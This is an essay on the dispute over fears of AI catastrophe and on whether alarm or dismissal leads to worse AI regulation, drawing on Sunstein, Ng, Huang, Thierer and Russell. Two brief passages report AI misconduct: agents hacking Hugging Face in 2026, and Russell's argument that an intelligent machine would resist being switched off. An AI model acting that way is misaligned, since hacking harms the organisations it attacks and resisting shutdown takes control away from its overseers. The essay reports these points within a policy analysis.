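# Dismissing fears of AI catastrophe and its effects on policy and institutions

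## What the dispute is about and where it came from

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that advanced systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others answer that the fear is overblown and that voicing it leads to bad law. The dispute is more than a decade old, but it became front-page news in September 2026. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote in a post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (reprinted in The Indian Express, *Gambling with our lives*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

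These messages came with different advice for lawmakers. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of AI models, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, while Huang thought existing law on liability and computer intrusion was enough. Neither position follows from an estimate of the risk alone. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely may still expect a frightened legislature to write a useless law, and someone who thinks it very unlikely may still want a competent agency to keep watch. Nobody has settled how likely an AI catastrophe is, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. This dispute is about how the warning and the soothing reply each affect those decisions.

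### Four kinds of message

People like Coxon worry about what researchers call an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Alarm* is a public message meant to raise concern about an AI catastrophe of this sort, whether or not the concern is sound. A dry academic lecture can count as alarm, and so can a viral post. *Reassurance* is a public message meant to lower that concern, with or without reasons. *Dismissal* is reassurance that treats the fear as unworthy of an answer, for example as science fiction, hysteria or a hoax. *Reasoned scepticism* is doubt about catastrophic risk that is argued from evidence and open to correction.

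Purpose marks out alarm and reassurance, while dismissal and reasoned scepticism depend on how a speaker treats the arguments. The categories therefore overlap. A sceptic who goes on television with good arguments in order to calm people down is reassuring them and reasoning with them at once. Truth doesn't enter into any of the definitions: a dismissal can turn out to be right about the risk, and a careful sceptic can turn out to be wrong. (Politicised scepticism, which is public doubt voiced for some purpose other than understanding the question better, is a matter of motive and can look like any of these from outside.)

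Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is a good test of the definitions. In early 2015, when Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, a journalist asked him about killer machines for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He granted that in hundreds of years Mars might be crowded and polluted and people might be dying there, but he said it was not productive to work on the problem yet. He also thought, on technical grounds, that human-level AI would need substantially different algorithms, because translation systems had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

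In that full version the remark is reasoned scepticism. It rests on claims about how far off the danger is and how machines learn, and later evidence could overturn either. One weakness is that, as the journalist noted, Ng didn't actually answer when asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. The comparison also depends on a premise Ng didn't state, that the warning time will be longer than the time needed to prepare. If making a very capable system safe takes decades of research, a danger decades away already needs attention.

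A shorter version of Ng's comparison is the one that spread. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots today was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He used Alpha Centauri instead of Mars at a symposium that was partly organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In one line, the comparison mostly makes the worry sound silly, and people who hear only that line hear a dismissal. Ng's own position was milder. He told the same San Francisco audience that he didn't object to committees studying the subject, but didn't want to sit on one.

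A flat "0%" is hard to classify, though it is stated like a measurement. Huang gave that figure for a single near date, for which a very low probability is much easier to defend than for the whole century. But under the ordinary rules of probability, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero, so a speaker who means "0%" literally is not open to correction. Most people who say it presumably mean "too small to bother with". That is reassurance, and whether it amounts to dismissal depends on whether the speaker then engages with the reasons on the other side.

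A paper arguing that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) is unlikely or far off is a clear example of reasoned scepticism if its premises are explicit enough for other researchers to attack. It isn't reassurance if its author wrote it to find something out and published it for colleagues, but a minister's speech that quotes its abstract to calm voters is. The speech may also leave out all the qualifications that made the paper respectable.

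When a government agency tests an AI model and announces that it is safe for the public to use, the announcement covers only that model on that date. It may lower concern about AI in general, but it is compatible with alarm about the technology. Coxon told an interviewer that current models carried no risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), also said that current models were no such threat, but in the same exchange he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as International Business Times reported. Statements about current products become misleading when audiences take them to be about the technology as a whole.

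The labels apply to messages, not people. For example, on the day of his hoax posts, Trump also said that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax*.

### From 2014 to May 2023

Stories of artificial beings that turn on their makers are much older than computers. An essay in the British magazine Prospect traces them from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* of 1818 through Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which factory-made robots wipe out humanity. A scientific version appeared in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that intelligent machines might design still more intelligent ones until they left humans far behind. The modern public dispute dates from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that people might fail to control a machine much cleverer than themselves. The physicist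 Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk took similar warnings to a far larger audience that year.

People in the field replied quickly. In early 2015, Ng told a summit that the worst case for AI was mass unemployment. A leading technical figure had just issued the third warning about AI's dangers since October, by the count in InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). AI researchers also disliked grand predictions of any kind because of their field's history. Early forecasts of human-like machines had not come true, and in the 1970s the disappointment cost British researchers much of their public funding.

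A more considered reply came in September 2016 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, written by the seventeen members of its first panel, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel argued that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to do so soon, since existing systems did particular tasks and each application took years of specialised work. This scepticism was reasoned, and readers can check its claim as the years pass. In their overview the panellists went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, but they gave no argument for this.

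The panel made an early version of the argument that fear leads to bad law. Its members thought pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation was probably inevitable. They wrote that misunderstandings about AI could feed opposition to technologies that might benefit everyone, and their closing guidelines added that this was a particular danger "against a background of scare-mongering". They thought "poorly informed regulation" that stifles innovation or drives it to other countries would be counterproductive. They also argued that a society that met AI mainly with fear and suspicion would make missteps that slowed the technology or pushed it underground, which would hold back work on making it safe.

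All of this was a forecast. The panel gave no example of a law that fear of AI had produced, and in 2016 hardly any existed. It also warned of errors in both directions, not only excessive caution. Officials without technical expertise might refuse to permit a promising application, or they might take the word of industry technologists and approve a sensitive one that nobody had properly vetted. The panel's first recommendation was to build expertise at every level of government. It did not oppose all regulation, but it rejected attempts to regulate "AI" in general because the risks differ so much from one use to another. As a model it cited privacy law, where a study of five countries had found that broad mandates with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement worked better than strict, detailed rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*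 soon agreed with the panel, noting that calls to regulate AI research were gaining ground and warning against regulating too broadly.

Another complaint was taking shape in the same years. In a 2017 talk, Ng argued that hype about evil AI served to whitewash a more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). He was going further than calling the fear premature. In his view, it did harm even if no legislature ever acted on it, because it drew attention away from job losses.

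Through these years sceptics could still present alarm about AI as the work of outsiders, though this was never quite accurate. The journalist who interviewed Ng in 2015 contrasted him, as someone who built AI systems for a living, with Musk and Hawking, who did not. But according to the same interview, Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. The contrast became untenable on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

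According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's preamble explained that it can be "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. Fear of sounding foolish is one plausible source of that difficulty. If so, dismissal was already affecting what experts would say in public. The signatories gave no probability, date or proposed rule, so a government could agree with the whole statement and still not know how much to do, if anything.

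### Two ways to get a rule wrong

A legislature facing an uncertain danger can regulate too much or too little. *Over-regulation* means adopting a rule that costs more than the expected harm it prevents, where expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. *Under-regulation* means failing to adopt a rule that would prevent more expected harm than it costs.

Invented numbers can illustrate the two errors. Suppose a rule imposes a burden of 10 units, measured in money or anything else, and halves the chance of a harm of 1,000 units. If the chance without the rule is *p*, the rule prevents an expected harm of ½ × *p* × 1,000 = 500*p*. That exceeds the burden only when *p* is above 2%. Now suppose lawmakers act on their estimate of *p* after months of alarm or reassurance, and that this estimate can be wrong.

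| True chance | Chance as it appears | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% (fear inflates it) | Adopt | Prevents 5, costs 10: a net loss of 5 |
| 5% | 1% (reassurance shrinks it) | Reject | Forgoes 25 to save 10: a net loss of 15 |
| 3% | 5% (fear inflates it) | Adopt | Prevents 15, costs 10: a net gain of 5 |
| 1% | 0.1% (reassurance shrinks it) | Reject | No loss: the rule was not worth having |

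The top row is over-regulation and the second row is under-regulation. In the other two rows, the public misjudges the risk, but the decision is still right. A misleading message does damage only when it moves the apparent chance across the threshold, so showing that a message exaggerates or understates the risk isn't enough to show that it leads to bad policy.

The loss from under-regulation is three times as large here only because of the numbers chosen. If the rule costs 20 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 4% and the losses swap, to 15 for the needless rule and 5 for the missing one. The size of the harm matters even more. If the harm is 1,000,000 and the rule costs 10, the rule is worth having at any chance above 0.002%. Extinction is the extreme case, which is why people who fear it can accept a low probability and still demand action, and why their opponents suspect that such arithmetic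 would justify almost anything. It is also why a probability of exactly zero appeals to anyone who wants no rule, since with stakes that high even a small probability could justify one.

The illustration assumes that the rule works. Suppose a hurried legislature writes one that costs 10 but removes only a tenth of the danger. If the true chance of catastrophe is 5% and the harm would be 1,000, the expected harm is 50. The rule prevents 5 of that, for a net loss of 5, even though everyone judged the risk correctly. Accurate alarm could therefore still lead to over-regulation if frightened lawmakers write worse rules. Reassurance could do similar damage if it leaves a government with nobody competent to write a good rule when it finally wants one.

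The question for each message, then, is which error it makes more likely and how much harm that error would do. People give three answers. Some argue that alarm pushes governments into costly and badly aimed rules, so playing down the fear protects good policy. Others argue that dismissal keeps institutions from preparing, and that after an accident they will write harsher and cruder rules than they would have written in calm. A third group rejects the choice between alarm and reassurance. They object to the existential-risk narrative, the public account on which advanced AI may end or ruin humanity's future and policy should be built around preventing that, because it distracts lawmakers from harms that AI is already doing. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes that by building rules around "a future fantasy" we "lose sight of where the real power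 lies", as Prospect quotes him. If he is right, a government can make both errors at once by regulating too heavily against extinction and too lightly against AI's other harms.

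## The case that fear leads to bad rules and reassurance prevents them

People who play down the fear of AI catastrophe often say that the fear does damage of its own, because frightened voters get frightened laws. They seldom set out the whole argument. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. People overrate vivid disasters that are very unlikely to happen.
2. Legislators give a frightened public the rules it asks for.
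3. Rules made in fear are costly, and governments rarely repeal them.
4. Credible reassurance lowers the fear.

If all four claims are true, calming people's fears about AI benefits them. Most of the theory comes from Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who wrote about pesticides and waste dumps long before AI became a political issue. His work strongly supports the claims about psychology and politics and partly supports the one about cost, but it offers almost no support for the claim that reassurance works.

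### Vivid disasters and neglected odds

People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, writes that many people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and that the share who hold it then declines steadily as the memory fades.

*Probability neglect* is a different mistake, in which people ignore the odds rather than misjudge them. Suppose a man pays $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. His expected loss was only 90 cents, so he is unusually cautious, but caution is a matter of taste. If he will also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, an expected loss of less than a cent, then a hundredfold drop in the danger has made no difference to him. Citing psychological experiments, Sunstein argues that people tend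 to do this when an outcome stirs strong emotion. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he describes the autumn of 2002, when two snipers killed ten people around Washington, D.C., and millions of others grew afraid to shop or mow the lawn.

Availability can raise lawmakers' estimate of a danger enough to make a rule seem worth having, while probability neglect keeps them from asking how likely the danger must be to justify one. Sunstein admits that it is hard to tell which mistake lawmakers are making in a particular case.

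The psychology is well supported, but it can also produce too little fear. People who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Many people also believe they are unusually immune to danger. According to The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, people who easily recall officials exaggerating a risk may also decide there is nothing to fear, which was a serious problem for some citizens of New Orleans.

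People have no AI catastrophe to remember, so the availability heuristic alone should lead them to underrate the danger. But Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, note that articles about AI repeatedly allude to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Such films can make a catastrophe easier to picture, but they can also make it easier to dismiss as fiction, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

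Kahan, Slovic and colleagues dispute Sunstein's diagnosis in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argue that people form views about risk that fit their cultural outlook, and that fights over regulation are partly about whose vision of society the law will endorse. If they're right, some apparent errors in judging risk are disagreements about values, which more accurate risk estimates won't resolve.

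### How a fear becomes a law

Individual mistakes matter more if they don't cancel out across a population. The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explain why they may not in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). An *availability cascade* is a self-reinforcing process in which repetition makes a risk seem more probable and more urgent. It usually begins with a striking event, and it has informational and reputational parts.

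The informational part doesn't require anyone to be foolish, because people who know little about a danger reasonably take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. But this can go wrong. In an invented example, a waste site is harmless, and each neighbour has a private hunch about it that is right two times in three. The neighbours speak in turn. There is a 1-in-9 chance (⅓ × ⅓) that the first two both have the wrong hunch and say that the site is dangerous. The third neighbour's own hunch may be that it's safe, but two hunches outweigh one, so she sensibly says "dangerous" as well. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the whole street ends up saying the site is dangerous because the first two neighbours guessed wrong.

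In the reputational part, people who know better, or at least have doubts, keep quiet or go along because they want approval and don't want to look callous. Their silence hides contrary evidence from everyone still making up their minds, which strengthens the informational part. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately set off this process *availability entrepreneurs*. Environmental groups do it when they publicise disasters, and so do companies that publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. News organisations contribute, because an outlet that pauses to check a frightening story loses ground to rivals that don't.

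Congress is badly placed to resist a mass demand for action, because its members want to keep their seats and its committees look at one danger at a time without comparing it to others. When a cascade produces such a demand, committee members "quickly yield", Kuran and Sunstein write. Their main example is Love Canal, a chemical waste site near Niagara Falls that raised fears of industrial waste sites within a few months. They say that scientists later found its alleged health hazards essentially unfounded, but that the fear of abandoned dumps and the policies it inspired persisted.

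This account of how fear can produce laws is persuasive, and it explains equally well how calm can prevent them. In the invented street, if the site really is poisonous, there is the same 1-in-9 chance that two early mistakes will convince everybody it's safe. Kuran and Sunstein write that if the first reports of contamination are mild, "anyone who sounds alarm bells will look foolish", and no outcry follows. They also describe cascades that make the risk of a crime seem lower, because victims who expect contempt don't report it. AI researchers who kept their worries to themselves before 2023 for fear of sounding silly may have been part of a similar cascade.

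Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent opponent of AI regulation, calls the 1999 article on availability cascades the most important paper he has come across in twenty years. But he writes in *Availability Cascades* that nobody can judge how important a topic is by whether it has set off a cascade or how large the cascade is. So a critic who shows that worry about AI spread by repetition has explained why people are talking about it, but still has to argue that they're wrong.

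The AI record gives only patchy support to the claim that legislators follow public fear. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the United States, almost 50 of them in California and over 130 in New York (Thierer 2025). But these bills had not become law, and legislators have many reasons for introducing bills. Thierer's running list of publications (2022) also includes a March 2025 article headlined *More States Reject Fear-Based AI Regulation*. If legislators followed public fear, they would be adopting such regulation rather than rejecting it.

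Andrew Ng gives his latest version of the argument in a 2026 letter to his readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He describes a large study in which a British group tested messages designed to raise alarm about AI. By his account, the claim that AI will cause human extinction "largely failed" with the public, messages about warfare and the environment did better, and messages about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He expects a flood of such messages and thinks they "easily" lead to regulations that leave everyone worse off. If he has the facts right, his general argument that fear leads to bad laws still holds, but the fear behind those laws is mostly not fear of extinction, so playing down extinction would do little to stop them.

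### The price of fearful rules

Sunstein's attack on the precautionary principle explains why we should expect rules driven by fear to do harm. In a strong form, the principle forbids an activity that might do serious damage until scientists show that it won't. But forbidding an activity is risky too. A ban on genetically modified crops may prevent ecological harm, but it may also deprive very poor people of cheap food. Applied consistently, the principle would prohibit both the crops and the ban. In *A Concluding Note* (2005), Sunstein calls the principle "literally incoherent" when people use it to demand aggressive regulation of unlikely risks. He thinks it appears to give guidance only because people focus on one conspicuous danger and overlook the rest. Policy scholars still use this idea. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats a regulation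 as a combination of reduced risks and new "countervailing harms".

For AI, the argument is that slowing the technology also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment. Lawmakers are likely to forget these people because they are harder to picture than a robot army.

Thierer has developed the AI version of this argument furthest. He uses the term *technopanic* for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. With Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, he argues that extreme language about AI can lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation". They grant that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them in a level-headed way. They quote Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who describe press coverage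 of a panic as a game of one-upmanship that rewards outlandish claims. The center is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that has made this case for a decade. In 2016 ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, published the report *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error and urged governments to let companies build AI as fast as they could.

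Thierer instead wants a presumption in favour of experimentation. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his view as letting experimentation proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", while targeted law deals with specific abuses. He does support some oversight. In his testimony, he asks Congress to block state laws on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), but he also proposes that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, oversee the safety of those models, and says that Congress can give it more authority and money. The weak point in his presumption is the requirement that a threat be near-term, because a danger that takes years to guard against has to count as grounds for restriction before it is near.

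Jensen Huang gave a simpler version of this argument in interviews in September 2026. He called it irresponsible to scare people, and he told CBS News, referring to existing liability law, "Apply that first". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang considers safety concerns legitimate and safety mainly an engineering problem. Huang also said the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

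Existing law already covers many harms, including incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company that has to pay for small accidents also has a reason to prevent large ones. But liability law makes companies pay only after the harm, and no company can pay more than it owns. The deterrent is too weak for harms that exceed a company's value, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue. Huang's proposal is therefore more convincing for ordinary harms than for the harm he was asked about.

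The opponents of fear-driven rules have several different rules in mind, and they offer different kinds of support for what each would cost.

| Rule | Who objects | Cost claimed | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Thierer | With licensing of computing, America would not have become the world's digital leader | A historical comparison, without a figure |
| Ceilings on the computing power used to train AI, and indefinite bans | Weiss-Blatt and colleagues | Lost or delayed innovation | Asserted |
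| Limits on open models, which anyone can download and adapt | Ng | The public loses free rivals to big companies' products | Asserted |
| Audits, impact assessments and state laws on frontier models | Thierer | Conflicting rules and paperwork, which hurt small firms most | Cost projections by other writers and complaints from three governors |
| Pauses | President Trump, as CBS News reports | China gains an edge | Asserted |

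Some of these rules have had little chance of becoming law. The ceilings and bans that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote come from essays by individuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted governments to cap training runs, track every advanced chip and if necessary bomb a rogue data centre. Michael Cuenco, a magazine editor, wanted an indefinite ban. R Street Institute (2023) also describes calls, based on catastrophic risk, for a global AI regulator. These proposals are as drastic as their critics say, but quoting an essay doesn't show that fear has produced a law.

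Some people who fear AI catastrophe accept part of the complaint about tone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and one of the best known of them, has written that "some of the least sensible voices" dominated earlier debates about AI risk and that they "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", according to the legal publication Lawfare.

The best figures on cost come from outside AI. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates that American rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life they save, while rules on certain carcinogens cost more than $10 million. They also cite an estimate that the government could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money, or the same number of lives for $31 billion less. They acknowledge that the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling is sceptical of the figures. Even if the figures are right,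 they measure how unevenly the United States regulates, and cascades are only "part of the explanation" for that. The extra 60,000 lives also suggest under-regulation, because the government could save those people and doesn't.

The evidence on AI rules is thinner. Thierer footnotes two articles by the policy analyst Will Rinehart, one on the cost of a California bill and one titled *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* Such estimates are useful, but they are projections, not records of what firms paid. Thierer also says that evidence shows Europe's precautionary approach "devastated" its digital economy, and cites newspaper reports on how small its technology industry is. Europe's industry is smaller than that of the United States, but regulation is only one of many differences between them, and much European technology law has nothing to do with AI catastrophe. Other scholars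 doubt that regulation and innovation trade off in this way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which itself holds that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification" more often than not, cites the law professor Anu Bradford's argument that the choice between them is false.

Ng argues mainly by analogy with nuclear power. He blames overblown fear of it for millions of premature deaths from air pollution, but gives no comparable number for AI. Huang told the podcast host Ezra Klein that predictions of doom could scare young people out of going to college, because they think AI will take the jobs they would train for (Scribner 2026, in *Enough predictions*). That would be a serious harm, but Huang offered no measurement of it, and it would come from fear of unemployment rather than fear of catastrophe.

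There are good theoretical reasons to expect rules made out of fear to last. Once a cascade has settled and a policy is in place, someone who privately doubts the policy gains little by speaking up alone, since one dissenter becomes unpopular and changes nothing. Younger people then learn about the danger from a public conversation that the cascade shaped. But Kuran and Sunstein add that such a consensus can be fragile, because it depends partly on doubters staying silent. A small shock can bring their doubts into the open, and the fear may even shift to the other side. They mention second-hand smoke, which went from a fringe worry to a widely accepted one within 25 years.

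Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in 2024 while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and in 2025 the legislature voted to delay it before it had taken effect. Thierer presents this as evidence that the law was badly made, and it probably is. It is also evidence that legislators can reconsider, so bad rules may not be permanent.

### Sunstein's remedy

Sunstein's remedies for fear are mostly institutional changes rather than efforts to calm people down. With Kuran he proposed a congressional committee to rank risks, cost-benefit analysis of new rules, review of agencies' evidence by outside scientists, and a public website with up-to-date facts about risks. They wanted these safeguards to slow officials down when the public demands instant action, and to free them to work on serious dangers that the public ignores. They said that proper safeguards would not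 necessarily mean more or less regulation.

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein replaces the precautionary principle with a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, close attention to costs and benefits, and "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards choices that will improve their lives while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

None of this amounts to reassurance, because someone who sets out to reassure has already decided that public concern should fall. A panel of outside scientists may report that a danger is smaller than people think, which will probably soothe them, but it may also report that the danger is larger. Kuran and Sunstein come closest to discouraging alarm in their qualified defence of laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They thought such laws at least as likely to do good as harm, but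 admitted that the threat of a lawsuit could also stop people from reporting real hazards.

Sunstein doubted that reassurance works. In 2002 he could find no evidence that any particular strategy reduces fear of an unlikely hazard. He wrote that discussing such a hazard tends to heighten concern even when the discussion is mostly reassurance, and his best suggestion was "Change the subject." Huang did the opposite when he said on national television that the world wouldn't end in 2030, because every such interview is another story about the end of the world. Sunstein had no AI messages to study, and only experiments with such messages can show whether AI is different. Still, the theory that supports the rest of the argument doesn't support the premise that reassurance works.

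Sunstein does see some value in relieving fear. The abstract of his 2002 essay, *Probability Neglect*, says that when people ignore how unlikely a harm is, government should generally inform them rather than cater to their fear. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, he and the economist Richard Zeckhauser compare police in squad cars with police on horseback. The cars may be better for catching criminals, but the sound of hooves does more to make people feel safe. They think reassurance matters most in a financial crisis, where fear makes people sell and the selling deepens the crisis. Fear of AI extinction may be unpleasant and may distort policy, but unlike fear in a financial crisis, it doesn't help cause the event people are afraid of.

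Insulating experts from the public has its own problems. Kuran and Sunstein concede that scientists may join a cascade instead of checking it, and that experts with models can be more overconfident than laypeople when events are hard to predict. Viscusi and Gayer give examples of government policies distorted by behavioural and political biases. An AI agency staffed by specialists might also overestimate or underestimate the risk, though at least it would have to show its reasoning.

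### When nobody knows the odds

Even if all four premises are true, the fear of AI catastrophe could still be correct. A critic who says people overrate a danger has to know roughly how large it is. Sunstein could do this for air travel because statisticians count the crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. When Klein cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang answered that such figures were not grounded in science. Scribner points out that Hinton had already told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess". But if nobody has grounds for estimating 10%, it's hard to see how anyone has grounds for saying that the public exaggerates the danger.

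Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Using AI as one of his examples, he asks whether the chance that it will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he doesn't think anyone can answer. Under that kind of uncertainty, some theorists recommend *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to an article in Lawfare, AI is a prime example of a technology that deserves this kind of precautionary strategy.

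Sunstein accepts maximin only in part. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million, compared with banning it, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would ban it, because a loss of $10 million is worse than no loss. That seems absurd when the possible gain is so much larger. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a society gives up by guarding against it. Both questions can often be answered without probabilities. For AI the worst case is extinction, which is a strong reason for precaution, but removing every worst case would also mean losing what he calls "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He offers no formula, but he concludes that it is reasonable to take "strong protective measures" where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and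 he names AI among the cases. He says "well, so be it" to the possibility that people will end up taking too many precautions.

So the scholar who did most to explain how fear distorts law does not think his theory settles the matter for AI. Defenders of the argument can still reply that a hurried rule can do net harm even when everyone has judged the danger correctly. That is true, and it's the strongest part of their case. But it supports calm drafting, competent staff and rules that lawmakers can revise, all of which a government could have while taking the danger seriously. To justify playing down the fear, defenders also need the premise that reassurance works, which has the least support of any in their argument.

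Sceptics could reply instead that the danger is too far-fetched to count. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of precaution Sunstein builds on, agrees that maximin should apply only to realistic threats. Ng made this kind of reply in his old argument about algorithms and training data. Huang's version in September was that the forecasters have a "literally horrible" track record. That is a reason to distrust their dates, but it is little evidence about a technology that has changed a great deal since they began forecasting.

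Huang's "0%" is a stronger claim than this argument needs. An opponent of a rule only has to show that the chance of catastrophe is too low to justify the rule, or that the rule wouldn't reduce it. Zero is much harder to defend, because one plausible route to disaster refutes it. The best excuse for saying zero is probability neglect. If frightened people ignore the difference between one in ten and one in a million, a truthful small number won't comfort them. Sunstein's 2002 essay opens with a remark by John Weingart, who wrote a book about waste disposal, that degrees of unlikeliness don't comfort worried people "unless one can prove that harm is absolutely impossible", and Weingart adds that such proof "itself is not possible".

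## The case that dismissal leaves institutions unprepared and brings harsher rules later

Nobody can prove that an AI catastrophe is impossible, so a government that plans as if it were is gambling. Critics think this is a bad gamble because dismissal delays preparation, makes insiders reluctant to report warning signs, makes officials lose credibility when events contradict them, and leaves lawmakers to write rules hurriedly after an accident. Each argument has its own premises and can fail without the others. The argument about hurried rules has the widest reach because it assumes only a serious accident, which even people who dismiss the risk of extinction may expect.

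### Waiting for a sign

The argument about delay assumes that making advanced AI safe, and training officials who can oversee it, takes a long time, and that nobody can say how long. It also assumes that institutions don't start this work until worrying about AI catastrophe is respectable, and that dismissal keeps it from becoming respectable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, defends the premise about time by comparing AI to an asteroid. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he asks whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He was answering Andrew Ng, who had compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell also thought Ng's comparison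 was false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggested a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The article draws on a chapter of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, and most of it lists examples of what he calls denial. Some experts had told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Others said that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will. The most common reply was that people can always switch the machine off. Russell answers that a very intelligent machine will anticipate this and try to prevent it, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because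 intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this does little to protect them from us. The Stanford panel had remarked, without support, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell suspected tribalism, an urge to defend the field against what sounded like an attack.

The catalogue mixes dismissal with reasoned scepticism. The calculator argument hardly deserves an answer, as Russell says. But Kelly gave a reason that others could examine, and so did the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Both may be wrong, and Russell gives good grounds for thinking so, but refuting their arguments doesn't show that those arguments delayed anything.

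Russell also replied to the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who had argued that calling attention to AI's risks was inappropriate because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of them. Russell objects that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail and then preventing those failures. An official who relies on that culture while mocking the people who point out risks weakens it.

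Russell offers mostly his own judgement as evidence that soothing talk has slowed governments down. In September 2023, he told an audience that governments had been "lulled into inactivity" by decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation, and that even sandwiches were much more regulated than AI systems (Fortune, 2023). He may be right about the lulling, but the message he blamed is about the effects of regulation, and a minister can believe it and still think AI is dangerous.

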